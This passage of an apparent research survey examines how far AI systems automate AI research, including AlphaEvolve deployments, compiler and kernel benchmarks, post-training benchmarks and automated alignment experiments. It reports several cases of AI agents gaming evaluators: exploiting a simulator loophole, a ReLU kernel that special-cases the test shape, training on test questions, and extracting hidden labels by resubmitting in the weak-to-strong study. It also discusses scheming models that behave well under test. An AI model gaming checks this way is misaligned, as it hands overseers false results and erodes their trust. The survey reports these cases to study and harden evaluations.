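In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had become a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. The next generation of TPUs includes a circuit it proposed. AlphaEvolve also improved how Spanner, one of Google's main databases, merges its stored files, which cut the data written to storage for each unit of new data by 20%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and the model's quality also improved. In July 2026, the Chinese technology site IT168 reported that Google had made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers.

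The 2026 update gives less detail than the white paper and rarely describes the evaluator or the baseline, so readers can't tell how hard the old versions were to beat. It also lists neural network building blocks and safety measures for frontier models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but gives no figures for them. These uses belong to areas that the forecast places later in the order of automation.

Some items in the update are not deployments, including a set of better cache replacement policies, the rules that determine what a processor drops from its fast memory when that memory is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve wrote these policies for a simulated processor. In two days it found one that raised instructions per cycle by 5.3% over the best earlier policy on a public set of Google workloads. On an older and more heavily studied set of programs,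 it took 18 days to gain 0.9%.

The simulator was a less convenient evaluator than Google's timer for kernels. A single full simulation could take more than 12 hours, and multi-core simulations often took two to four days. The team therefore scored candidates on short runs and retested the promising ones on long runs, where some of the early gains disappeared. AlphaEvolve also exploited a loophole in the simulator, which had been written for human researchers acting in good faith. The language models also sometimes ignored instructions, including the hardware limits. Gupta and colleagues describe the two-day search as free of human intervention, but they checked by hand that the final designs could be built.

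### Compilers

A compiler can inline a function, which means replacing a call to it with a copy of its code. This removes the overhead of the call and may allow further simplifications, but it can make the program larger. Finding the best combination of calls to inline is impractical for large programs, so compilers rely on rules of thumb. LLVM's handwritten inlining rule is 2,115 lines long.

Compiler developers were using machine learning before they began using language models. LLVM includes a framework called MLGO that lets a trained neural network make decisions about inlining and register allocation, which is the choice of which values to keep in the processor's few fastest storage slots. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inlining network currently in use was trained about two years earlier. Google uses inlining to shrink software such as Chrome on Android.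 Earlier methods for training these networks used a proxy evaluator, which measured the size of randomly chosen pieces of code compiled separately instead of the size of the finished program. AI therefore reached production without an exact evaluator in training, although engineers could easily measure the finished programs before adopting the network.

Language models came next. *Large Language Models for Compiler Optimization* (2023) trained a model on millions of code samples to choose which LLVM optimization steps to apply. The compiler carried out the steps, so a poor choice could make a program slower but not incorrect. Magellan goes further and uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite the compiler's decision rules. It has similar protection against incorrect programs because LLVM checks that inlining a call is legal before it consults the rule.

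Magellan scores a candidate rule by rebuilding the compiler, using it to compile a large Google search application and measuring the size of the result. The search started from a rule that never inlines. After a day and a half, it had a rule that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. When a separate tuning program set the numerical thresholds, the search passed a 5% reduction in about five hours. The evolved rule was 143 lines long and reduced size by 8.79% on average across more than ten of Google's production programs, compared with 8.52% for the neural network.

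Making programs faster proved much harder than making them smaller. Speed tests require running the compiled program, and the timings are noisy. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled after 60 rounds with a rule 2.4% worse than LLVM's. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, it failed to beat LLVM in 100 rounds, which took about a week. The search beat LLVM's rule by 0.61% when the team gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from Gemini 2.5 Pro as a starting point.

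This is a rare case in which the search system and the type of compiler decision stayed nearly the same while the evaluator changed. The noise-free measurement, which took few resources, led to a larger gain in much less time, consistent with the forecast. But the goal changed too. The speed search also had to improve on a compiler that already used the best available performance techniques, so there may have been less left to gain.

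Results on other compiler tasks were mixed. For register allocation, the search found a rule that gives every value the same priority, which came within 0.15% of the handwritten rule's performance but didn't beat it. In XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, Magellan's rules for simplifying computations beat the handwritten ones by 7%. On a contest problem about dividing a model's work among chips, Magellan matched the top human entries after a week.

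Only the neural network is known to be in use as an inlining rule. Chen and colleagues present Magellan's rules as ready to deploy but don't report that anyone has merged them into LLVM. In its May 2026 update, Google credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for compiler strategies that made software nearly 9% smaller. This figure is close to Magellan's 8.79% and probably comes from the same tests.

### Running the system as the check

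*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this pattern to computer systems research, which covers networks, databases and operating systems. It argues that language models can produce many possible solutions, so the hard part is finding out which ones work. This is fairly easy for performance problems, because researchers can put the new algorithm into the system or a simulator, run a typical workload and measure speed or cost. Correctness is often easy to check too. For example, a test can confirm that a load balancer has assigned every task to a machine. The argument covers a large part of the field, since more than a third of papers at the leading conferences have a performance algorithm as their main contribution.

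The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. Each run took hours and cost $20 or less. One task was to finish a computing job by a deadline using spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but can be taken away at any moment. The best published rule took any spot instance it could get when a job fell behind, and it could lose a lot of time switching between machines. The evolved rule skips an instance that seems unlikely to last, if there is still time to wait. It saved 7% more than the published rule on average.

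Another task came directly from AI infrastructure. Some large models consist of many specialized parts, called experts, which an algorithm has to spread evenly over the available chips as demand changes. OpenEvolve's algorithm did this in 3.7 milliseconds, compared with 19.6 for an unpublished one from a leading AI company. The size of the speedup is uncertain, because these times imply a factor of five, while the same paper's summary table gives two and a later paper by the group gives 13.

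Not every task went well. An algorithm for compressing a model's weights used about as many bits as the existing method but made the model's score at predicting text 14.2% worse. On a database problem, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues think was probably in the language model's training data. When they relaxed the problem's constraints, OpenEvolve found a better schedule than the published algorithm's.

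Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, followed up with ten tasks and three search systems, and ran each experiment three times, which gives a better idea of a typical result. On moving data cheaply between clouds, they found no improvement over the published method. With GPT-5 as the language model, the three systems' average solutions cost 10% to 52% more than the human one. On the spot-instance task, only one of the three beat the published rule on average with GPT-5. A gain reported from the best run can therefore overstate what a researcher should expect from one attempt.

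### The work left to people

All of these results fall short of the unsteered grade, because people chose the problem and set up the search. Cheng and colleagues divide systems research into five stages: formulating the problem, building a way to evaluate solutions, designing a solution, testing it and writing the paper. Their method automates only the design and testing of solutions. In a survey of 31 PhD students, these two stages took about 42% of research time. The running times in the study exclude the hours or days that researchers spent preparing prompts and evaluators.

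Part of the remaining work is deciding what counts as better. For the experts task, the researchers combined load balance and the algorithm's speed into a single score with equal weights, but they struggled to decide how much each should matter. A starting point that looks helpful can also make the results worse. On the spot-instance task, the search did better when it started from a simple rule than from the best published one, which left it less room to explore.

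*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* found a similar pattern in mathematics problems. The set of solutions a search could consider affected the result far more than the search algorithm, and expert knowledge in the prompt made the search more efficient. The people who set up a search may therefore deserve much of the credit given to the system.

People also have to repair evaluators. In one of the Berkeley tasks, some candidates earned high scores by skipping a stage of the evaluation. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which tested a search agent on 24 problems, found that the existing evaluator for a signal-processing task could be gamed. Its developers corrected the evaluator and excluded the old scores from their comparisons.

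AI may take over some of this preparation. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own proxy evaluators to guide a search for better algorithms. The agent helps decide how to measure progress, but the research goal and the set of experiments stay fixed.

### The problem of selection

AlphaEvolve can't run without an automatic evaluator, so its successes include no tasks that lack one. Without such tasks for comparison, its successes can't show that an exact evaluator is necessary. Wei's history of benchmarks has a similar weakness.

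Selective reporting makes the evidence harder to interpret. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in about 20% of more than 50 mathematics problems and matched it in about 75%. For Google's own systems, they describe four problems, all of them successes. That list can't establish a success rate because it may omit failures, and companies have little reason to announce that a search found nothing. The Berkeley papers are more useful here because they include tasks that didn't improve.

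The successful tasks also had other features that make automation easier. Cheng and colleagues say their approach works best when the evaluator is reliable and takes few resources to run, and when the change is confined to a small piece of code. Current systems do poorly on consensus protocols, for example, in which many machines must agree despite failures, because the necessary changes affect several interacting parts. This fits the rival explanation that AI first automates self-contained work. Commercial value matters too, since recovering 0.7% of capacity is worth far more to Google than to a company with a few hundred machines.

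Among tasks that all have an evaluator, Magellan's results for size and speed suggest that better evaluators help. The Berkeley group's weight-compression task, which failed, was also among its slowest to evaluate, with a 12-hour run. These are only a few cases. They fit the version of the forecast in which evaluators affect how fast a task improves, but provide much less support for the version in which an exact evaluator is necessary.

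### When one benchmark takes hours

Data systems, such as databases and key-value stores, are a harder test because their performance is clearly defined but slow to measure. Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, used an AI research system called Jitskit to design data structures for specific hardware. Testing one candidate under different numbers of simultaneous operations took about four hours, so the search ran for weeks. At that rate, testing 1,000 candidates one after another would take about 167 days. In the Berkeley follow-up, 100 rounds of search took between one and eight hours, an average of at most five minutes per round.

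Shortening the benchmark speeds up the search but gives the system less information for choosing its next design. Zheng and colleagues propose having a language model read each new design and reject weak ones before they are benchmarked. This reduces the number of benchmark runs, but the model can make mistakes and could discard an unusual design that would have performed well.

The benchmark was also exact only for speed. With a budget of $50, Jitskit produced a fast key-value store that silently lost some user data, exploiting a gap in the written consistency requirements. Another design passed its tests and ran very fast but contained a data race, an error in which simultaneous operations interfere with one another. The researchers found it only by inspecting the code. Such errors may appear only under rare timings, and there are far too many possible timings to test them all. The evaluator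 as a whole was therefore expensive and inexact, even though anyone could read a candidate's speed off a chart.

To close this gap, Zheng and colleagues want a formal specification of what the system must do and a proof checker to confirm that each promising design satisfies it. Someone would still have to check that the specification matches what users need. Zheng and colleagues doubt that stronger models alone will solve the problem, because a benchmark takes the same time whichever model wrote the candidate. But a model that needs a tenth as many candidates would cut the 167 days to about 17, so better proposals could make this kind of research practical well before its benchmarks get faster, though they would not make the correctness tests more reliable.

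## Automatically scored experiments on training code, architecture and data

Experiments allow a fairer comparison between areas than deployed systems do. Researchers can give an agent (a language model that runs code and uses other tools) the same kind of task in kernels, training code, architecture and data, each with a fixed metric and a limited budget. If the forecast is right, agents should do best on kernels and training speed, or at least improve fastest there.

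### Kernels

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. In each task, a language model has to write a kernel that produces the same output as the PyTorch code in less time. The evaluator compares the outputs and times the kernel. In early results, even the best kernels from several models were on average only 1.05 times as fast as the originals.

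In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, showed that much of the problem was a lack of search. The group removed 45 flawed tasks, including some that a program could pass by returning a stored answer because the output barely depended on the input. It added 14 tasks based on newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per task, and new attempts could build on the faster kernels already found. With this agent and better prompts, the three models from the original test reached a speedup of 1.81. Taking the best kernel from any model raised this to 2.01, and results were still improving after 200 attempts.

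Doubling the speed of plain PyTorch code is far from doing a kernel engineer's job. METR estimated that leading AI companies spend about five engineer-years optimizing each model architecture they serve. METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints, and the test did not compare them with human engineers.

By 2026 the models were better, but stricter tests lowered their scores. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at each task, with no feedback between attempts. GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under the original rules but only 0.88 times as fast under the new ones, and no model matched PyTorch on average under the new rules. Most of the drop came from turning on a PyTorch setting in the baseline that makes matrix multiplication much faster with little loss of accuracy. The original benchmark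 left it off, so a kernel that merely used the same hardware feature counted as a large speedup.

The rest of the drop came from kernels that gamed the evaluator. One task was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. KernelBench drew its test inputs from between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed with a measured 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues repaired the check by also running every kernel on inputs three times as large, a hundredth as large, and with their signs reversed. A kernel that fails on any of these gets no credit, and the ReLU kernel fails when the signs are reversed. The evaluator needed two repairs within a year and a half of its release, though it had seemed close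 to exact.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, measure kernels against the limits of the chip instead of against PyTorch. For 235 tasks drawn from AI models, software calculates *T*_SOL, the shortest time in which the chip could do the arithmetic and move the data. If a baseline program takes *T*_b and the new kernel takes *T*_k, the score is

1 / (1 + (*T*_k − *T*_SOL) / (*T*_b − *T*_SOL))

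A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the chip's limit scores 1. Nvidia's agents achieved a median score of 0.732, closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. Speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the limit, so a kernel ten times as fast as PyTorch could still be more than ten times slower than the chip allows. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool for calculating these limits, reports that the chip could run KernelBench's single operations 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch and its whole models 54.6 times as fast.

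The checks on SOL-ExecBench flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions as gaming, and people still review a kernel before it becomes a new baseline. In a funding request on Manifund, the maintainer of another kernel benchmark reports disqualifying several impressive-looking wins after auditing the runs.

### Training speed

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup.

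These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and the human figure is the time needed to reach a speedup of 4, not the largest speedup a person could achieve. The comparison between models is more reliable because the test stayed the same. The average speedup rose about seventeenfold in 11 months.

Anthropic's test measures only how fast the code runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model similar to GPT-2 to a set quality in the shortest time, so they can also change how the model learns. Each attempt requires a training run, but speed and quality are easy to measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which agents searched many training configurations and beat the human baseline.

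Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program (2026) applies the same idea on a single chip. An agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs a short training session and measures the result. The program inspired follow-ups such as *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to look for new architectures. The loss that autoresearch measures is an exact evaluator for someone who wants the best possible small model, but a proxy for a company that wants to know whether the same changes would improve its next large model.

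### Why small tests can mislead

Architecture and data research depends on proxies of this kind, but the ranking of ideas can change with scale. Suppose design A has a loss of 2.00 at 20 million parameters, counting only the part that a better or larger model could remove, and each tenfold increase in size cuts this loss by 10%. Design B starts at 2.05 but improves by 12% each time. A is still slightly ahead at 200 million parameters (1.800 against 1.804), but B is ahead at 2 billion (1.59 against 1.62). A search at 20 million parameters would reject B no matter how many candidates it tried or how precisely it measured their loss.

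A filter that keeps only the best tenth of a dataset may score highest in a short test, but a long training run would use up that tenth and have to repeat it.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) provides some evidence on how often small-scale gains last. An automated system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, using about 10,000 hours of chip time. The researchers retested about 150 of the designs at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved state-of-the-art results. They then tested the top five at a larger scale. The best scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, a human design, on an average of several benchmarks. Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

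Many of the gains therefore survived a seventeenfold increase in size. But the retest covered only designs that had passed the first stage, so it is unknown how many good designs were rejected there. The 0.97-point gain is also the best of several results, so luck probably contributed to it. Models with 340 million parameters are tiny by commercial standards, and success at that size doesn't guarantee success in production. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents studied how weak models can supervise stronger ones, and Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

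It can also be hard to tell a better architecture from better tuning. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) separated the two in 3,106 experiments on molecules and ordinary language. It recommends searching for architectures when the data has a large vocabulary and long sequences, and letting the agent tune only numerical settings when the vocabulary is small and the sequences are short.

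### Twelve areas under the same rules

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to holding the design constant across areas. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent receives the code of at least three strong human methods and has to improve one component, such as part of an architecture or a training objective. It can't exceed the limit on model size or change shared settings such as the number of training rounds. The new method has to work in at least three settings, and the agent gets at most three tests before it submits. Running the whole benchmark takes about 705 hours on H100 chips, an average of five hours per task.

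On each measurement, the weakest human method scores 0 and the strongest scores 50. The best human methods average 42.6 across the areas, because different methods win on different measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 came first among the agents with 36.0, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 34.9. The results for some of the areas were:

| Area | Best human method | Best of five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 |
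| Deep learning, including architectures and losses | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Language models, including pretraining | 43.7 | 43.8 |
| Systems and efficiency, including kernels and compression | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Trustworthy learning, including attacks and privacy | 45.6 | 39.4 |
| AI for science | 43.3 | 34.4 |

The forecast would put systems and efficiency near the top. But the best agent trailed human methods there, while agents matched or beat human methods in deep learning and language models. Small differences between areas are weak evidence, because each area has only 8 to 18 tasks and the best agent was picked after the results were known. The limit of three tests also removes the main advantage of an evaluator that takes little time or compute, so any lead for systems work should be much smaller here than with equal budgets.

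When a full-sized test would take too much computation, Lyu and colleagues use a smaller one only if it ranks the existing human methods in their published order. This check makes the smaller test more credible, but a new method could still behave differently at larger scale.

In a separate experiment, agents had to choose the scale of their training runs themselves. For five language-model training tasks, they could replace two full runs of a 345-million-parameter model with up to 20 tests on models as small as 51 million parameters. Only GPT-5.4 did better than before, and scores generally fell, even though the agents could have kept to full-sized runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower despite using its budget aggressively. Small experiments are therefore of little use to an agent that can't judge which ones to run or how far to trust them.

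More search didn't solve this problem. When OpenEvolve had access to two of a task's three settings, its scores on those two held steady or rose with more search, while its score on the hidden setting fell. Expert reviewers also found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been given and presented the result as new.

### Post-training and data

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, a benchmark to improve on and ten hours with one H100 chip. The agent receives no training data or starter code, so it must find or generate the data and choose a training method. The chip costs up to about $30 per run. The human baseline is the official post-trained version of the same model.

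Across four base models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the official versions. Showing the base models a few worked examples first raised their score to 18.1%. Agents improved quickly, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

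Later results are much closer to the human standard. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 4.5% for the base model and 44.8% for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. Claude Opus 4.6 had closed 36%, but that figure is an average across all four base models, so the two are not strictly comparable.

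The companies' versions also have to do many things well, while an agent trains for one benchmark at a time, which helps it on narrow targets. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting the company's finished model as their own. A language model checks for this, and flagged runs get only the base model's score.

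PostTrainBench allows a comparison between exact scoring and judgment, because programs score five of its benchmarks while a language model judges creative writing and health advice. On Qwen3-4B, agents beat the official version both on function calling, which a program scores, and on health advice, where Kimi K3 reached 34.9% against 29.6%. On competition mathematics, where answers are trivial to check, the best agent reached only 18.9%, against 26.7% for the official version. Exact scoring did not predict which targets agents could match here, although part of the gain in health advice may come from answers that the judge scores highly without their being better advice.

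Follow-up systems focus on data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes two of them, DataMaster and ANDES. DataMaster explores alternative datasets as branches of a tree and shares findings between branches. ANDES uses reports on a model's weaknesses to guide the generation of new data. RSI-Dojo produces many post-training tasks so that developers can train a model on successful attempts. This can turn data work that once had no ready evaluator into training material for the next model.

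### When stricter checks did not help

PostTrainBench's targets differ in difficulty as well as in scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the evaluator. A preregistered experiment by Chen and colleagues at the Shenyang Institute of Technology, published in November 2026, changed only the checks, in two domains. In factory scheduling, a language model wrote rules for ordering jobs, based on real production orders. In vehicle computing, it wrote rules for how much work cars should hand to roadside computers, based on Beijing taxi routes.

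The model produced 20 rules in each of 100 sessions per domain, and the researchers matched every session with 20 random rules. Three verifiers of increasing strictness then filtered the same rules. The system picked the rule with the best training score from those that passed and tested it once on new data.

The researchers had predicted that stricter verifiers would increase the model's lead over the random rules. In factory scheduling, the lead was 0.28 with the two weaker verifiers and 0.38 with the strictest, but the increase was not significant. In vehicle computing, the lead fell from 0.10 to 0.06. An unplanned analysis suggested that the candidate rules, rather than the strictness of the verifiers, explained the results. The best random rule beat the model's best rule in about half the pairs, and combining the two sets would have significantly improved the scheduling results.

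The model had only half a billion parameters, and the factory data contained just 154 distinct orders. The two weaker verifiers were also nearly interchangeable, picking the same rule in 199 of 200 pairs. Strictness affected only the final selection, because the model always received feedback from the middle verifier while it was writing, and all three verifiers used the same training score to choose among the rules that passed. The experiment is evidence against adding more pass-or-fail checks when the candidates are weak, but it didn't test whether a score that is easier to compute or more exact would speed up a search.

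### What one trial costs

The cost of a trial is where the areas differ most. At $3 per hour of chip time, the upper price that Rank and colleagues use for an H100, it works out as follows:

- *A kernel.* Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the benchmark's tasks because very short runs gave an unreliable signal, and its ReLU test now takes about 7 milliseconds. SOL-ExecBench runs each kernel 180 times, including warm-up runs, on about 16 sets of inputs. At 7 milliseconds per run, this takes 20 seconds and costs about 1.7 cents.
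- *A small training run.* The architecture search used about 10,000 hours for 1,773 experiments, or 5.6 hours each, which costs about $17.
- *A series at growing scale.* Suppose that researchers train one design at 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 million parameters and increase the training data in proportion. The computation grows with the square of the model's size, so the four runs cost 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 times $17. The total is about $74,000.

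The same $74,000 would pay for about 4.4 million kernel timings or 4,400 small training runs. The largest run in the series would also take nearly four days on 256 chips.

These figures exclude the cost of the language model that writes the candidates. In METR's tests, running the kernels accounted for 27% of the agent's cost with GPT-4o and 2.5% with o1. If the 300 attempts on a task cost $35, the most METR spent, each attempt cost about 12 cents. A small training run would then cost roughly 150 times as much as an attempt, rather than 1,000 times. Making kernel timing cheaper would therefore save little, but a cheap and reliable substitute for the full series would be a large advance.

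Agents can make progress even when each trial takes hours. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compared agents with the best published results on 25 scientific tasks. On forecasting carbon levels, where training takes four and a half hours, the best agent improved on the published result by 14.7%.

### Whether the predicted order appears

| Task | Evaluator | One trial | Human comparison | Recent AI result |
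|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, without search | Output comparison and timer | Cents | Only PyTorch's existing code | 0.88 times PyTorch's speed |
| Kernels, with search | The same, scored against the chip's limit | Cents | None | Median score of 0.732 |
| Speed of training code | Correctness checks and timer | One run of a small training program | Speedup of 4 in four to eight hours | Speedup of about 52 |
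| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to reach a set quality | One small training run | Human baseline | Above the baseline |
| Architecture | Loss and benchmark scores of small models | About $17 | Mamba2: 0.34 points above DeltaNet | 0.97 points above DeltaNet |
| Post-training and data | Score on the target benchmark | Up to $30 | 44.8% for the official Qwen3-4B | 36.5% |

The final scores do not follow the forecast's order. Agents are far ahead of the human baseline on training speed, and an automated search has found architectures that beat human designs. But the best model without search still writes kernels that run slower than PyTorch's. Much of this difference comes from the choice of baseline. PyTorch's matrix routines reflect years of expert work, so they are much harder to beat than an ordinary training script. Few of these tests measure people directly. RE-Bench, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues,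 includes 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, but it covers only seven research-engineering tasks.

Rates of improvement are just as hard to compare, partly because they depend on the starting point. *AutoBCI* (2026) had several language models design networks for reading brain signals. Over six rounds, Qwen's best design improved by 16.9 percentage points and Claude Opus's by 3.0, yet Opus finished almost eight points ahead because its first designs were much better. Gains on different tasks, such as a seventeenfold rise in training speed and a doubling of post-training scores, also have no common unit.

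In these experiments, agents made rapid progress on tasks with very different evaluators once researchers supplied a metric and let them work toward it. This is strong evidence against the version of the forecast in which AI needs an exact evaluator. The version in which evaluators affect only the speed is still possible, because the comparison that covered the most areas limited every agent to three tests.

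The order of automation may be clearer in production than on benchmarks. Once engineers have confirmed that a new kernel is correct, they can use it and measure the saving immediately. An architecture that performs best at 20 million parameters still has to be tested in a series of larger runs, each far more expensive than the last, and someone has to choose which candidates to test. AI could therefore beat experts on architecture and kernel benchmarks at about the same time, while its kernels reach production much sooner.

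## Experiments in automating alignment research

The forecast is that alignment research will be automated last, because nobody can safely measure its true outcome. Whether this delays automation depends on how much alignment work can be done without that measurement, and alignment researchers disagree about how much can.

### The argument for late automation

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that alignment research is harder to automate than capabilities research. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares the feedback available to each. A developer who wants an AI system that makes money can have it manage a virtual trading account, then a real one, and then try to raise the value of a company. Each test is riskier than the last but more direct, and the developer can learn from a failure. Developers can eventually test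 even a vague capabilities idea by checking whether the next model's benchmark scores improve. They can't safely run such a direct test of an alignment method for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They can ask experts whether the research looks good, but training agents on the experts' answers rewards the agents for making research look good.

A system with a hidden goal may also look aligned, because it has a reason to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents without hidden goals would make mistakes that reviewers miss. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Some of the remaining errors would be unlike human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes,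 but in alignment a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

Someone also has to combine many findings into one estimate of how safe a system is. Suppose a system passes ten tests, each of which a safe system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the tests are independent and scheming was as likely as not beforehand, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, in which case any system would pass them. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect unrecognized links of this kind to be more common when copies of one model do all the research. No program can score such an estimate, and experts often disagree about how much a given result shows.

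### The reply

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that much of the field already has measurable goals. His examples include automated red-teaming, in which AI attacks a set of safeguards to test whether they hold. Automated auditing measures how well current models behave. One model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior, and another grades what happens. Leike considers auditing a very imperfect alignment metric, but the best available. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, letting agents optimize for it, and fixing it until it is hard to game.

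Leike also says that choosing research directions takes only a very small part of alignment researchers' time. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. He thinks people need to build a system that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They would still be able to read that system's work. But he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

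In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between these two. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work only has to raise a number, which is common in capabilities research. In what he calls normal science, experiments or proofs can test a claim, though someone still has to interpret them. In conceptual research, people can do little more than think about whether an argument is right. He places a large part of alignment research in normal science and expects AI to automate it sooner than the conceptual part. The automated researchers could then test ways of checking conceptual work.

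One objection is that normal science also depends on conceptual thinking. In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter describes two published measurements of how quickly the body reabsorbs certain brain chemicals, one about ten times the other. The commenter thinks one of the experiments measured something else, an error that repeating it would not have revealed. People can usually check a flaw that an AI system points out, but they can't easily check its assurance that it has missed nothing. Carlsmith answers that capabilities research faces the same difficulty. This is a good answer about the order of automation, because a problem that slows both fields doesn't make alignment the last to be automated. But he agrees with another commenter that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

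### The weak-to-strong experiment

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an experiment on an alignment problem where results can be scored. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In the experiment, a weak model stands in for the people and a stronger model stands in for the advanced system. The strong model has to learn a task from examples labeled by the weak model, without copying the mistakes in the labels.

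The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and *S* is the strong model's accuracy with only the weak model's help. Suppose *W* is 60% and *C* is 80%. A method that achieves an *S* of 65% recovers a quarter of the gap between *W* and *C*, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0.97 would require an *S* of 79.4%.

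The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each had a separate workspace and access to a shared forum and a store for code. They never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the performance gap recovered (PGR). Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, and then chose its own ideas and experiments.

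Two of the researchers spent seven days on the problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, over 800 cumulative hours, and their work cost about $18,000.

People could score higher than the two researchers did. The researchers tuned four published methods and did not try to invent new ones. Assuming eight-hour days, they worked about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents also saw their score on the test data after every submission, so some of their lead may come from fitting that data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without the starting suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored well short of 0.97, though still almost three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the results worse.

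The agents gamed the evaluator in several ways:

- On a mathematics task, an agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model.
- On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and read off whether it worked.
- Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept whichever scored best.
- Some agents changed their answer to a single test question and resubmitted. With only two possible answers, the change in PGR revealed the correct one.

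Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. They used only the chat task for the search because the mathematics and coding tasks were too easy to game.

The researchers then tested whether the agents' methods also worked on the mathematics and coding tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse on coding, where it relied on guesses that the model could not make well.

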